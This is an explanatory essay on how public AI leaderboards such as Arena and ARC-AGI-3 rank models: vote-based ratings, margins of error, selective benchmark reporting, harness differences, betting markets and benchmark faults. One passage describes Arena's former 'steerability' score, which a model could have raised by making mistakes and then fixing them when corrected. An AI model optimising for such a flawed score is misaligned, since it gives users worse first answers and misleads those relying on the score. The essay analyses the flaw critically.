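# AI leaderboards as public contests and as scientific evaluation

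## How a public ranking of AI models is made

A leaderboard is a published list that ranks AI models by score and changes as new models are added. Most entries on the well-known lists are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write prose and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Companies and universities release new ones nearly every week, too many for anyone to try them all, so people use leaderboards to compare them. Developers quote the rankings in announcements, and technology news sites report who holds first place.

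Critics regard the most popular leaderboards mainly as marketing and public spectacle. Defenders reply that they measure something real, often better than a test with fixed questions can. Much of the argument depends on how the scores are produced.

### Tests, votes and matches

The most common method is to test every model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and list the results on a leaderboard. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes two leaderboards that combine several such benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard accepted models from anyone and tested them all in an identical set-up, with the same questions in the same order. HELM, which a Stanford research centre maintains, covers only models that the centre selects.

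Fixed tests cost little to run, and other people can repeat them. But they need an answer key, and many chatbot requests, such as those for a cover letter or holiday plan, have no single correct answer. A crowd-voted arena doesn't need a key. Members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the researchers who built the best-known arena, distinguishes two choices: whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether a key or a person judges the answers. Weekly programming contests, for example, combine fresh problems with checkable solutions.

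Models can also play each other at games such as chess, where the rules determine the winner without a jury or an answer key. The result has the same form as a vote ("A beat B"), so the same mathematics can rank the players. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the best-known arena's rankings, includes examples that apply it to professional basketball and tournaments of the video game Super Smash Bros. A match is direct evidence of skill at that game, but showing how far the skill carries over to other work requires separate evidence.

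### One vote on Arena

The best-known crowd-voted arena began as a doctoral research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under a research collective called LMSYS. The launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes from the first week. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a step towards independence. The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users. Later that year, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes across all its rankings, which by then covered text, images, video, web development and other work.

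A vote starts with a visitor typing a prompt of any kind. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then presses a button to prefer A, prefer B, call a tie, or reject both answers as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site shows the models' names only after the vote, which stops people from voting for a famous name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if the voter cast them while the names were hidden, and the site filters out conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

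In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, which ran to January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 243,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The conversations were mostly brief, averaging 1.3 turns, and about 77% were in English.

Arena, not the visitor, selects the models for each matchup. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each publicly available model normally has about the same chance of appearing, though new and leading models appear more often. A model joins the ranking only if the public can use it and its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Companies may also test unreleased versions under code names. If a company later releases one of these versions, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Since September 2025, the site has also removed votes from users whose voting pattern looks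 statistically abnormal, such as those who seem to click at random.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Chess solved this problem long ago with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and treats the gap between two ratings as a prediction of the result. For models A and B with ratings of the same names, the formula is

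P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The formula gives a model a 1/2 chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and a 10/11 chance, or odds of ten to one, of beating an opponent rated 400 points lower. It uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave these chances the same, and a rating of 1500 has no meaning by itself.

Chess federations raise a player's rating after a game if the player did better than the formula predicted, and lower it if the player did worse. Arena did the same at first, then switched to fitting all the votes at once with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Chiang and colleagues preferred this model because it gives better estimates. In its original form, it assigns each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). Multiplying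 the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to the Elo scale and gives the formula above.

A computer searches for the set of ratings under which the votes people cast would have been most probable. With only two models, the rating gap is easy to work out by hand. If A wins 535 votes in 1,000, the odds are 535 to 465, and the gap is 400 × log10(535/465), or about 24 points. With hundreds of models, the search also uses indirect evidence. If voters prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, the ratings imply that they would prefer A to C by four to one, even if no one has compared A with C. Arena also gives less weight to each vote on a pair that it showed often, so that its choice of match-ups does not bias the result.

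That inference from A to C is an assumption about voters, and it can be wrong. Voters might like B's jokes better than C's and C's code better than A's, in which case ratings on a single scale can't describe their preferences exactly. Chiang and colleagues accept this and calculate the margin of error with a method that stays valid for large numbers of votes even when the rating model is only an approximation.

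The table below shows the standings for the week of 16–22 November 2026. The ratings, margins and vote counts come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column applies the formula to the gap between each model and the leader. Words such as "High" and "Max" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes | Leader's expected share of wins |
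|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 53% |
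| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 54% |

The models in first and seventh place are 1527 − 1503 = 24 points apart, so the exponent is −24/400 = −0.06. Ten to that power is about 0.87, and 1/(1 + 0.87) is about 0.53. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the leader should win about 53 of every 100 direct comparisons with the seventh-place model. A visitor who tried both models a few times would be unlikely to notice which ranked higher.

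A user would notice larger gaps. The ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November also includes Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, at 1305. The leader should beat it about 78% of the time.

### Why close ranks are ties

Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, and a different batch of voters would have produced a slightly different figure. The "±" in the table shows this uncertainty. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1527 ±10 means that its rating plausibly lies between 1517 and 1537, a range called a confidence interval. Arena's published code computes 95% intervals, which means that if the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited supply of similar votes would give. More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes roughly four times as many.

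When the intervals of two models overlap, the votes are not enough to determine which is ahead. For example, Gemini 4 Argon, in second place, has an interval from 1515 to 1525, most of which lies inside the leader's. Arena therefore publishes both a plain rank and a "rank spread", which gives the best and worst places the model could hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of the model's own.

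By this rule, Gemini 4 Carbon could be first to third, or perhaps fourth, since its rounded interval just touches Muse Wonder's. Claude Fable 5.2, listed seventh, could be as high as third or fall outside the top ten. Arena's own page for 22 November listed Claude Opus 4.6 seventh and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, one point behind. Neither list is wrong, since a one-point difference decides the order but is almost no evidence of which model is better.

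The first-place model's interval goes no lower than 1517, and the interval for Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh place, goes no higher than 1512. The leader's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it is small. An interval shows whether a difference is likely to be real, while the formula shows how large it is, and readers of leaderboards easily confuse the two.

Ratings of new entries deserve the most caution. Gemini 4 Neon (High) had a rating of 1518 in the ranking that Arena (2026) posted on 18 November, and 1513 in the table for the week ending 22 November. The change is well within its margin of nine points, but a headline written on 18 November would have put the model three points from second place. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December 2025 table based on only 52,096 votes, contains a much more extreme case. Its top model, from the Chinese company Baidu, had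 a rating of 1503 ±47 based on 179 votes, with a rank spread from 1st to 38th.

### What the margin of error leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for the random error that comes from a limited sample, but not for a bias that the votes share. Arena found two such biases in 2026, after it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had been answering earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the statistical fit to absorb each effect. Without this correction, more votes of this kind would have narrowed the intervals but left the scores wrong.

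*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which reanalyses Arena's released votes, notes that the data do not identify the voters and that one person may have voted many times. If a few people vote very often, a confidence interval calculated as if each vote came from a different person will be too narrow.

Even a ranking free of these faults may not measure what its readers suppose. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. MedQA, a medical benchmark, takes its questions from professional licensing examinations. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer examination questions, but weaker evidence that it would help a frightened patient who describes the symptoms badly and leaves out half of them. Votes raise the same issue, because voters may prefer answers that are not correct or useful. Arena uses the phrase "The Official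 AI Ranking" in its website's title, while IT之家 prints a note under its weekly tables warning that they reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability.

Fixed tests are vulnerable to contamination, which occurs when test items appear in a model's training text. If that text included a web page that reprinted MMLU questions with their answers, the model could score well by recall, and no one could tell from the score. Sayed and Schuldt suggest keeping the questions private or continually replacing them. Visitors to a crowd-voted arena bring their own prompts, so the questions keep changing and the arena largely avoids contamination. Chiang and colleagues gave this as one of their main reasons for building one.

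Goodhart's law applies to every ranking method: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. One of Arena's scores for agents, models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task, shows how this could happen. Until 30 September 2026, the "steerability" score recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to pass, while being right the first time earned it no credit. A developer training a model to raise this score could have succeeded with one that often made mistakes but fixed them when corrected. Arena has since changed the score to cover every turn that it can judge. It did not report that anyone had exploited the old version, but developers had an incentive to do so while the score was public and a high score was valuable.

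By 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking rested on 9,241,799 votes, enough to estimate the scores of the longest-listed leading models to within three or four points. Those votes measure how often visitors to one website prefer one anonymous answer to another. A hospital choosing software needs different information, as does an official deciding whether a new model is safe to release. A ranking can therefore be statistically precise and still be poor evidence for the questions people use it to answer. Critics and defenders of the popular leaderboards mainly disagree about how often this is true, and for which readers.

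## The view that popular leaderboards are products for public attention

Critics focus on what companies and audiences use the scores for, whether or not the scores are accurate. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), studied how developers announce new models and concluded that the benchmarks in these announcements act mainly as "flexible narrative devices" in a story of progress. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and argue that commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmarking as a whole, often at the expense of wider social concerns.

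On this view, a popular leaderboard is an attention product, meaning that its makers or users value it mainly because people watch and quote it. The term does not imply fraud, since a football league table is also an attention product and is accurate.

The view combines three claims: companies choose which results the public sees, audiences follow rank much as they follow sport, and publishing a ranking creates some of the competition it describes. Each claim needs its own evidence because one could be true and the others false. For instance, selective advertising might be common even if nobody outside the industry cared who ranked first.

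### Which results companies show

Baack and colleagues observe that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where models are compared. They picked eleven leading developers, partly by their models' performance on Arena, and read the announcements of all 139 models these developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. The researchers recorded 231 different benchmarks by hand and sorted them by what each benchmark's creators said it measured.

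Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%. A customer trying to compare two companies' new models from their announcements would often find few tests in common.

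Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning" or under skills for agents, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had helped create. None of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety.

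Criticism of a test seemed to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's appearances in the announcements came after that report.

Baack and colleagues infer from this that developers put market positioning ahead of practical scientific comparison when they choose benchmarks. The inference is plausible but goes beyond what they observed, because they read announcements and did not interview the people who wrote them. Their data cover one year, so they can't show whether benchmark selection was worse than in 2023 or 2024. They also left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests, so the absence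 of safety benchmarks is evidence about what companies advertise but little evidence about what they test.

The 63.2% figure counts each benchmark once, no matter how many announcements included it, so it doesn't mean that 63.2% of the published results lacked a rival's score for comparison. At least one of the same five tests of general knowledge appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, and few companies would use some specialised tests even if they all chose their tests honestly.

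Selective display can mislead readers even when the tests themselves are sound. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and each is equally likely to win any one of them. There is about a 99% chance that both models win at least five, which lets each company publish a chart of five tests that its own model won. Every number on both charts would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would wrongly conclude that the advertised model was better.

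The tests in this example are sound, and the problem is the selection of which results to report. An independent leaderboard can solve this by fixing the list of tests in advance and publishing every result. To that extent, the study is evidence against announcements more than against leaderboards, and even gives a reason to want leaderboards. The wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam are a different kind of fault, because they would distort a model's score even if no company quoted it.

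### One model with two scores

A company can also choose among several scores on the same test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one set-up and 70.3% with another. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from a statement by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software that presents the game to the model and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company. It keeps the notes a model writes down but discards the model's private reasoning after each move.

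OpenAI objected to this arrangement in a July 2026 post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its engineers noticed that the model had to work out the game afresh at every move, and that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. They turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

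In September ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways, using what it calls a "provider adapter" for the second set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
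| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A writer who wanted one number could have chosen any of these twelve. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gave the highest, 99.9%, without naming the set-up. ARC Prize's social media post gave 63% first, then 99% "via a new provider adapter harness". Marcus (2026) reproduced that post in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day it appeared, when it already had 293,000 views.

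OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can. Brockman described this as a personal belief and left users to judge. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

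Some journalists chose the opposite headline. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) compared the 99.9% with the 62.7%. That title overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features turned on, so most of the remaining gap to 99.9% must have come from the newer model. EconoTimes (2026) put both scores in its headline. It also noted that OpenAI had reported no Astra result on GDPval, a test of professional work, although OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

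When GPT-6.2 followed in November, the Brazilian technology site TecStudio ran the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which gave the 100% score and noted that users were reporting faults, but did not mention the special set-up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, said at the top of the article that the score came only with that set-up. OpenAI itself had less to do with the headline this time. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) presents the models as "a new standard for professional work", and ARC-AGI-3 is not among the nine tests that Mowshowitz lists from its charts. However, Mowshowitz calls those charts "somewhat selected", and one of the nine is an internal OpenAI test.

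ARC Prize holds that each set-up measures something worth knowing. The standard harness compares companies under equal conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a paying customer gets. The best model on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which set-up is used. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness. That is well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

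A single column of scores can hide differences in how entries were tested. The summary list in ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry, including 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score matches the result on the standard harness, while the September score matches the result with the adapter. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a remarkable improvement in two months, but the list makes it look larger.

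Other companies' models are just as sensitive to the set-up. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's list. Strands was testing its own product, so its figure deserves some caution. How models compare with people also depends on the standard used. ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set. A model that scores 60% would be well short of the first standard but above the second.

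The episode is good evidence that companies and newspapers choose their headlines, but it does little to show that the test itself is a product for public attention. Outsiders could check the headline only because ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, along with the costs and an explanation of what each set-up measures.

### What "state of the art" implies

Announcements often describe a score as "state of the art", meaning the best result so far. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra used the phrase for six fields in one sentence, from cybersecurity to professional work. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, examines what must hold for such a claim to be true. Most readers take the phrase to mean that a model is clearly better than its rivals on most tasks. A leaderboard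 that ranks models by average score shows only that one model's average is higher than another's.

A model can rank first on a leaderboard that averages scores across tasks even if another model does better on most of them. In an invented example, model A scores 80 on each of four tasks and 95 on a fifth, for an average of 83. Model B scores 82 on all five, for an average of 82. Model A ranks first, although B scores higher on four of the five tasks. If the organisers dropped the fifth task, B would lead by two points.

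The ICML paper reports that cases like this are common. It compares the top models on each of ten public leaderboard benchmarks from different fields, checking whether the leader's advantage is large enough to matter, holds across tasks, and remains when a dataset is removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the advantage failed at least one of these checks. Often a few unusual datasets produced the whole gain, even on benchmarks with many tasks.

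This standard is demanding because a leader fails it by missing any one property. The result therefore doesn't show that half of the leaders were ranked wrongly. The critics want the wording of a claim to match its evidence, which would require no new experiments, and they don't ask anyone to abandon the leaderboards. In the example above, an accurate announcement would say that A has the highest average because of one task. Few marketing departments would choose that wording, and the critics argue that nothing in the present system requires them to.

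Baack and colleagues cite Alexander Campolo's related argument that declaring a new state of the art is partly a performance. The declaration reports a result and sets a new target for other researchers to beat. A small lead can therefore redirect a good deal of work, whether or not it reflects a real difference between the models.

### An audience for first place

Press coverage suggests that some people outside the industry follow the rankings, which makes the comparison with sport more than a figure of speech. IT之家 reports on Arena's standings every week, much as a sports page covers a league. On 16 November 2026 it announced a "new king" from Google after Gemini 4 Carbon entered in first place with 1526 points. The model in second place, also from Google, had 1522. Under the rating formula, a four-point lead means that the leader should win 50.6% of direct comparisons. IT之家 said in the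 same article that the two models were level within the margin of error.

The following week's report from IT之家 described a new model entering in third place and displacing the previous holder. It also recorded that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had fallen five places and that its rating had gone from 1485 (±10) to 1482. Both reports cover China's models as a national team, with separate paragraphs on the progress of the "domestic camp", and the table for 16 November adds rows for Chinese models outside the top ten.

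People also bet on leaderboards. Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, lets customers bet on which company will lead the coding average of LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, the company in first place at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026 wins, and later corrections to the leaderboard do not count. Kalshi lists nine companies, and if any other company finishes first, all nine contracts become worthless.

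That last rule could matter, because a model from Abacus.AI, which has no contract, was in fifth place at the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best entry. Traders were paying nearly 60 cents for a contract on Anthropic, which implies a chance of about 60%, but a panel of eight experts gave OpenAI 36.7% and Anthropic 35.0%.

Polymarket, a rival exchange, runs a monthly market on which company has the best AI model. Its 2025 contracts defined "best" as the highest score in Arena's text ranking. About five weeks after the "AGI era" briefing, 商傳媒 reported odds for October 2026 of 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and less than 1% for OpenAI. OpenAI's low odds make sense as a forecast of Arena's list, on which no OpenAI model was in the top ten in November, but would be strange as a judgement of its technology. Meta's chances rose from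 about 1.5% to 3.5% when it released Muse Wonder. The gambling press also covers these markets, in articles such as OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*.

The rules of such contracts closely fit the critics' description. A contract pays the same whether the top model leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten points at the specified minute, regardless of the margin of error. Its holder therefore has a reason to care about the ranking but not about whether the difference in scores is real.

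Still, odds alone don't show how many people are betting or how much money they have at stake, and one site's weekly column is a small sample of the press. A betting market also doesn't discredit the ranking it is based on, since people bet on inflation figures and election results too, and governments measure those with great care. Press coverage of AI also varies. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis in which reporting on AI often takes companies' claims at face value, and another, of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, in which journalists treat AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as open to dispute. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that some people follow rankings because they care about first place for its own sake, though their number is unknown.

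### How a ranking can create the race it reports

*AI as a Sport* (2024), a sociological paper by Will Orr and Edward Kang, traces competitive benchmarking from a shared set of handwritten characters in the 1960s through government-backed common tasks in the 1980s to the Netflix Prize of the 2000s. Orr and Kang argue that researchers gradually came to treat winning on a shared dataset as the natural way to show that a system is good, although the choice of dataset was often arbitrary. Similarly, the agreed rules of a sport determine who wins, but not whether the winner's skill matters outside the sport.

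In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking affected American law schools and the people in them. They use the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. One mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Applicants treat a small difference in rank as a real difference in quality, so stronger students choose the higher-ranked school, and the next year's figures confirm the order. Another is that rankings reduce unlike qualities to one number, which makes a school with an unusual mission look like a worse version of a conventional one. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, and some manipulated the figures, for example by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

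Jelena Brankovic, Leopold Ringel and Tobias Werron extend this argument in *How Rankings Produce Competition* (2018), which deals with universities. Two universities in different countries may have no reason to think of each other as rivals until someone publishes a list that ranks them both. The list makes reputation scarce, since only one university can be first, and regular publication keeps the order changing. The universities then compete for the regard of the list's readers.

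Arena's standings in November 2026 show how this scarcity works. Muse Wonder had a rating of 1511 in both of IT之家's weekly tables but fell from third to fourth, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 1503 but fell from sixth to eighth. Neither model had become worse at answering questions. They lost places because rivals had released new models, and their developers could recover those places only by doing the same. A company that watched its rank therefore had a reason to hurry, even though its rating had not changed. Arena also has a reason to keep people watching, since it sells evaluation services. These had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

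There is some direct evidence that AI developers react to rankings. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test. In July 2026, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 led OpenAI's engineers to study some of the model's attempts and publish a case for different settings. But these are individual cases, and Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected publications that criticise benchmarks, so their review can't show how common such behaviour is. AI companies would also compete for customers, staff and investment without leaderboards, and nobody has yet established how much rankings add to that competition.

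The law-school comparison has a further weakness. *U.S. News* asked academics and lawyers to rate schools by reputation, so last year's rank could directly influence this year's. Arena prevents this by hiding the models' names until after the vote. A high rank may still bring a company money and users that help it build a better model, but the model's later rank would then reflect a real improvement that the earlier rank helped to produce.

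A race for first place is therefore not bad in itself. If a leaderboard measures something users need, developers who compete on it will make more useful models, whatever their motives and however large the audience, but if it measures something else, their effort is wasted or does harm. The sociological argument explains why a ranking has power over the companies on it, but whether that power does any good depends on what the scores measure.

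## The view that public rankings are sound measurement

Defenders of public rankings can accept that people follow them like sport and still argue that the scores are good evidence about the models. Arena's founders argue this for rankings based on votes. Other defenders, some of whom have doubts about Arena, point to machine learning's long record of shared tests or to competitions with strict rules.

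### Arena's case for votes

Arena's founders wanted a test that no developer could memorise. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measures how many prompts were new in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The researchers used software to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7, where identical text scores 1. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day, and fewer than 1% matched a question in a widely used benchmark.

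Some of the duplicate prompts were greetings, and many came from users who put the same question to several pairs of models in a row. Others were stock riddles that visitors like to try on each new model, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Developers could prepare for those riddles, and they can also prepare for familiar kinds of request. A model trained on thousands of cover letters will write the next one easily, even if the request is worded differently. Fresh prompts therefore rule out most memorised answers, but they don't prevent practice on similar requests. Such practice matters less because most requests in ordinary use are also of familiar kinds.

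The founders chose blind comparison partly because voters only have to pick the better of two answers. If they gave marks out of ten instead, some would be strict and others generous, and Chiang and colleagues saw no practical way to hold a large crowd to one marking scheme.

To find out whether the crowd chose well, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, faced one of two weaker models. They gave the prompts and unlabelled answers to experts, who checked the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The crowd agreed with an individual expert in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The table shows how often each group preferred GPT-4-Turbo.

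| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The crowd and the experts picked the same winner, but the crowd favored it by a smaller margin. Under the rating formula, the crowd's 81.2% corresponds to a gap of about 254 points and the first expert's 89.4% to about 370.

Large samples can make up for careless voters if their mistakes are random. Suppose careful judges would prefer model A to model B in 53% of comparisons, and one voter in five presses the wrong button. A will still win 51.8% of the votes (0.53 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.2), and about 3,000 votes between the two models are enough to distinguish that share from an even split. Arena collects far more votes than that for most leading models. A panel of experts would need 200 hours to make 3,000 comparisons at four minutes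 each.

The 2024 study provides only modest support for today's rankings. Its experts were graduate students at Berkeley, where Arena began, and the models they compared were very unequal. The ten leading models in November 2026 were within 26 points of one another, and crowds and experts may agree less often on pairs that close. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These mistakes may not be random, since voters who overlook factual errors help whichever model makes more of them, and adding more voters does not fix this.

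Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, also makes a political argument for the site. In the 2026 post *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy, because votes are "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But a democracy has a defined electorate, while anyone who visits Arena can vote. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and noted that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. The audience has grown enormously since then and may now be more typical of the public, but its size alone can't show that.

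A stronger point in Arena's favour is that it has published much of its data. By April 2025 it had released 1.5 million prompts for research, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025). That July, LMArena (2025) added 140,000 conversations from the text arena. Critics were able to reanalyse Arena's votes only because the site had released them.

### Faults in fixed tests

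Arena's defenders can also point to errors in the benchmarks used as an alternative. The most quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, which gives error rates for nine common benchmarks. The rates range from 2% for a set of school mathematics questions in MMLU to 42% for GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic.

These figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which looks for an efficient way to find bad questions, and they are not error rates for whole tests. If an average score sums up a model's ability, models that do well overall should tend to do better on each question. A question that weak models answer correctly and strong models get wrong is therefore suspicious. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each benchmark by a measure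 of this kind and asked experts to check only the 50 most suspicious. In the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The AI Index appears to have printed the number of faulty questions as a percentage.

For GSM8K as a whole, an earlier review had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid, and the expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%. That is still a serious fault, because the best models answer nearly every question correctly and a few bad questions can determine how they rank. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the earlier review and the second-highest after it.

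Some of the faults were in the marking software. For a GSM8K problem about the total price of some popsicles and ice creams, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai examination, a scanner had misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Truong and colleagues also found a bad question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The question is a request, in Australian slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, and is meant to test whether the model will write a harmful stereotype. Models that failed to interpret the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better.

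In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped to create. A model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software, and automatic checks hidden from the model determine whether each repair works. OpenAI had three software engineers review every task for quality in 2024. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

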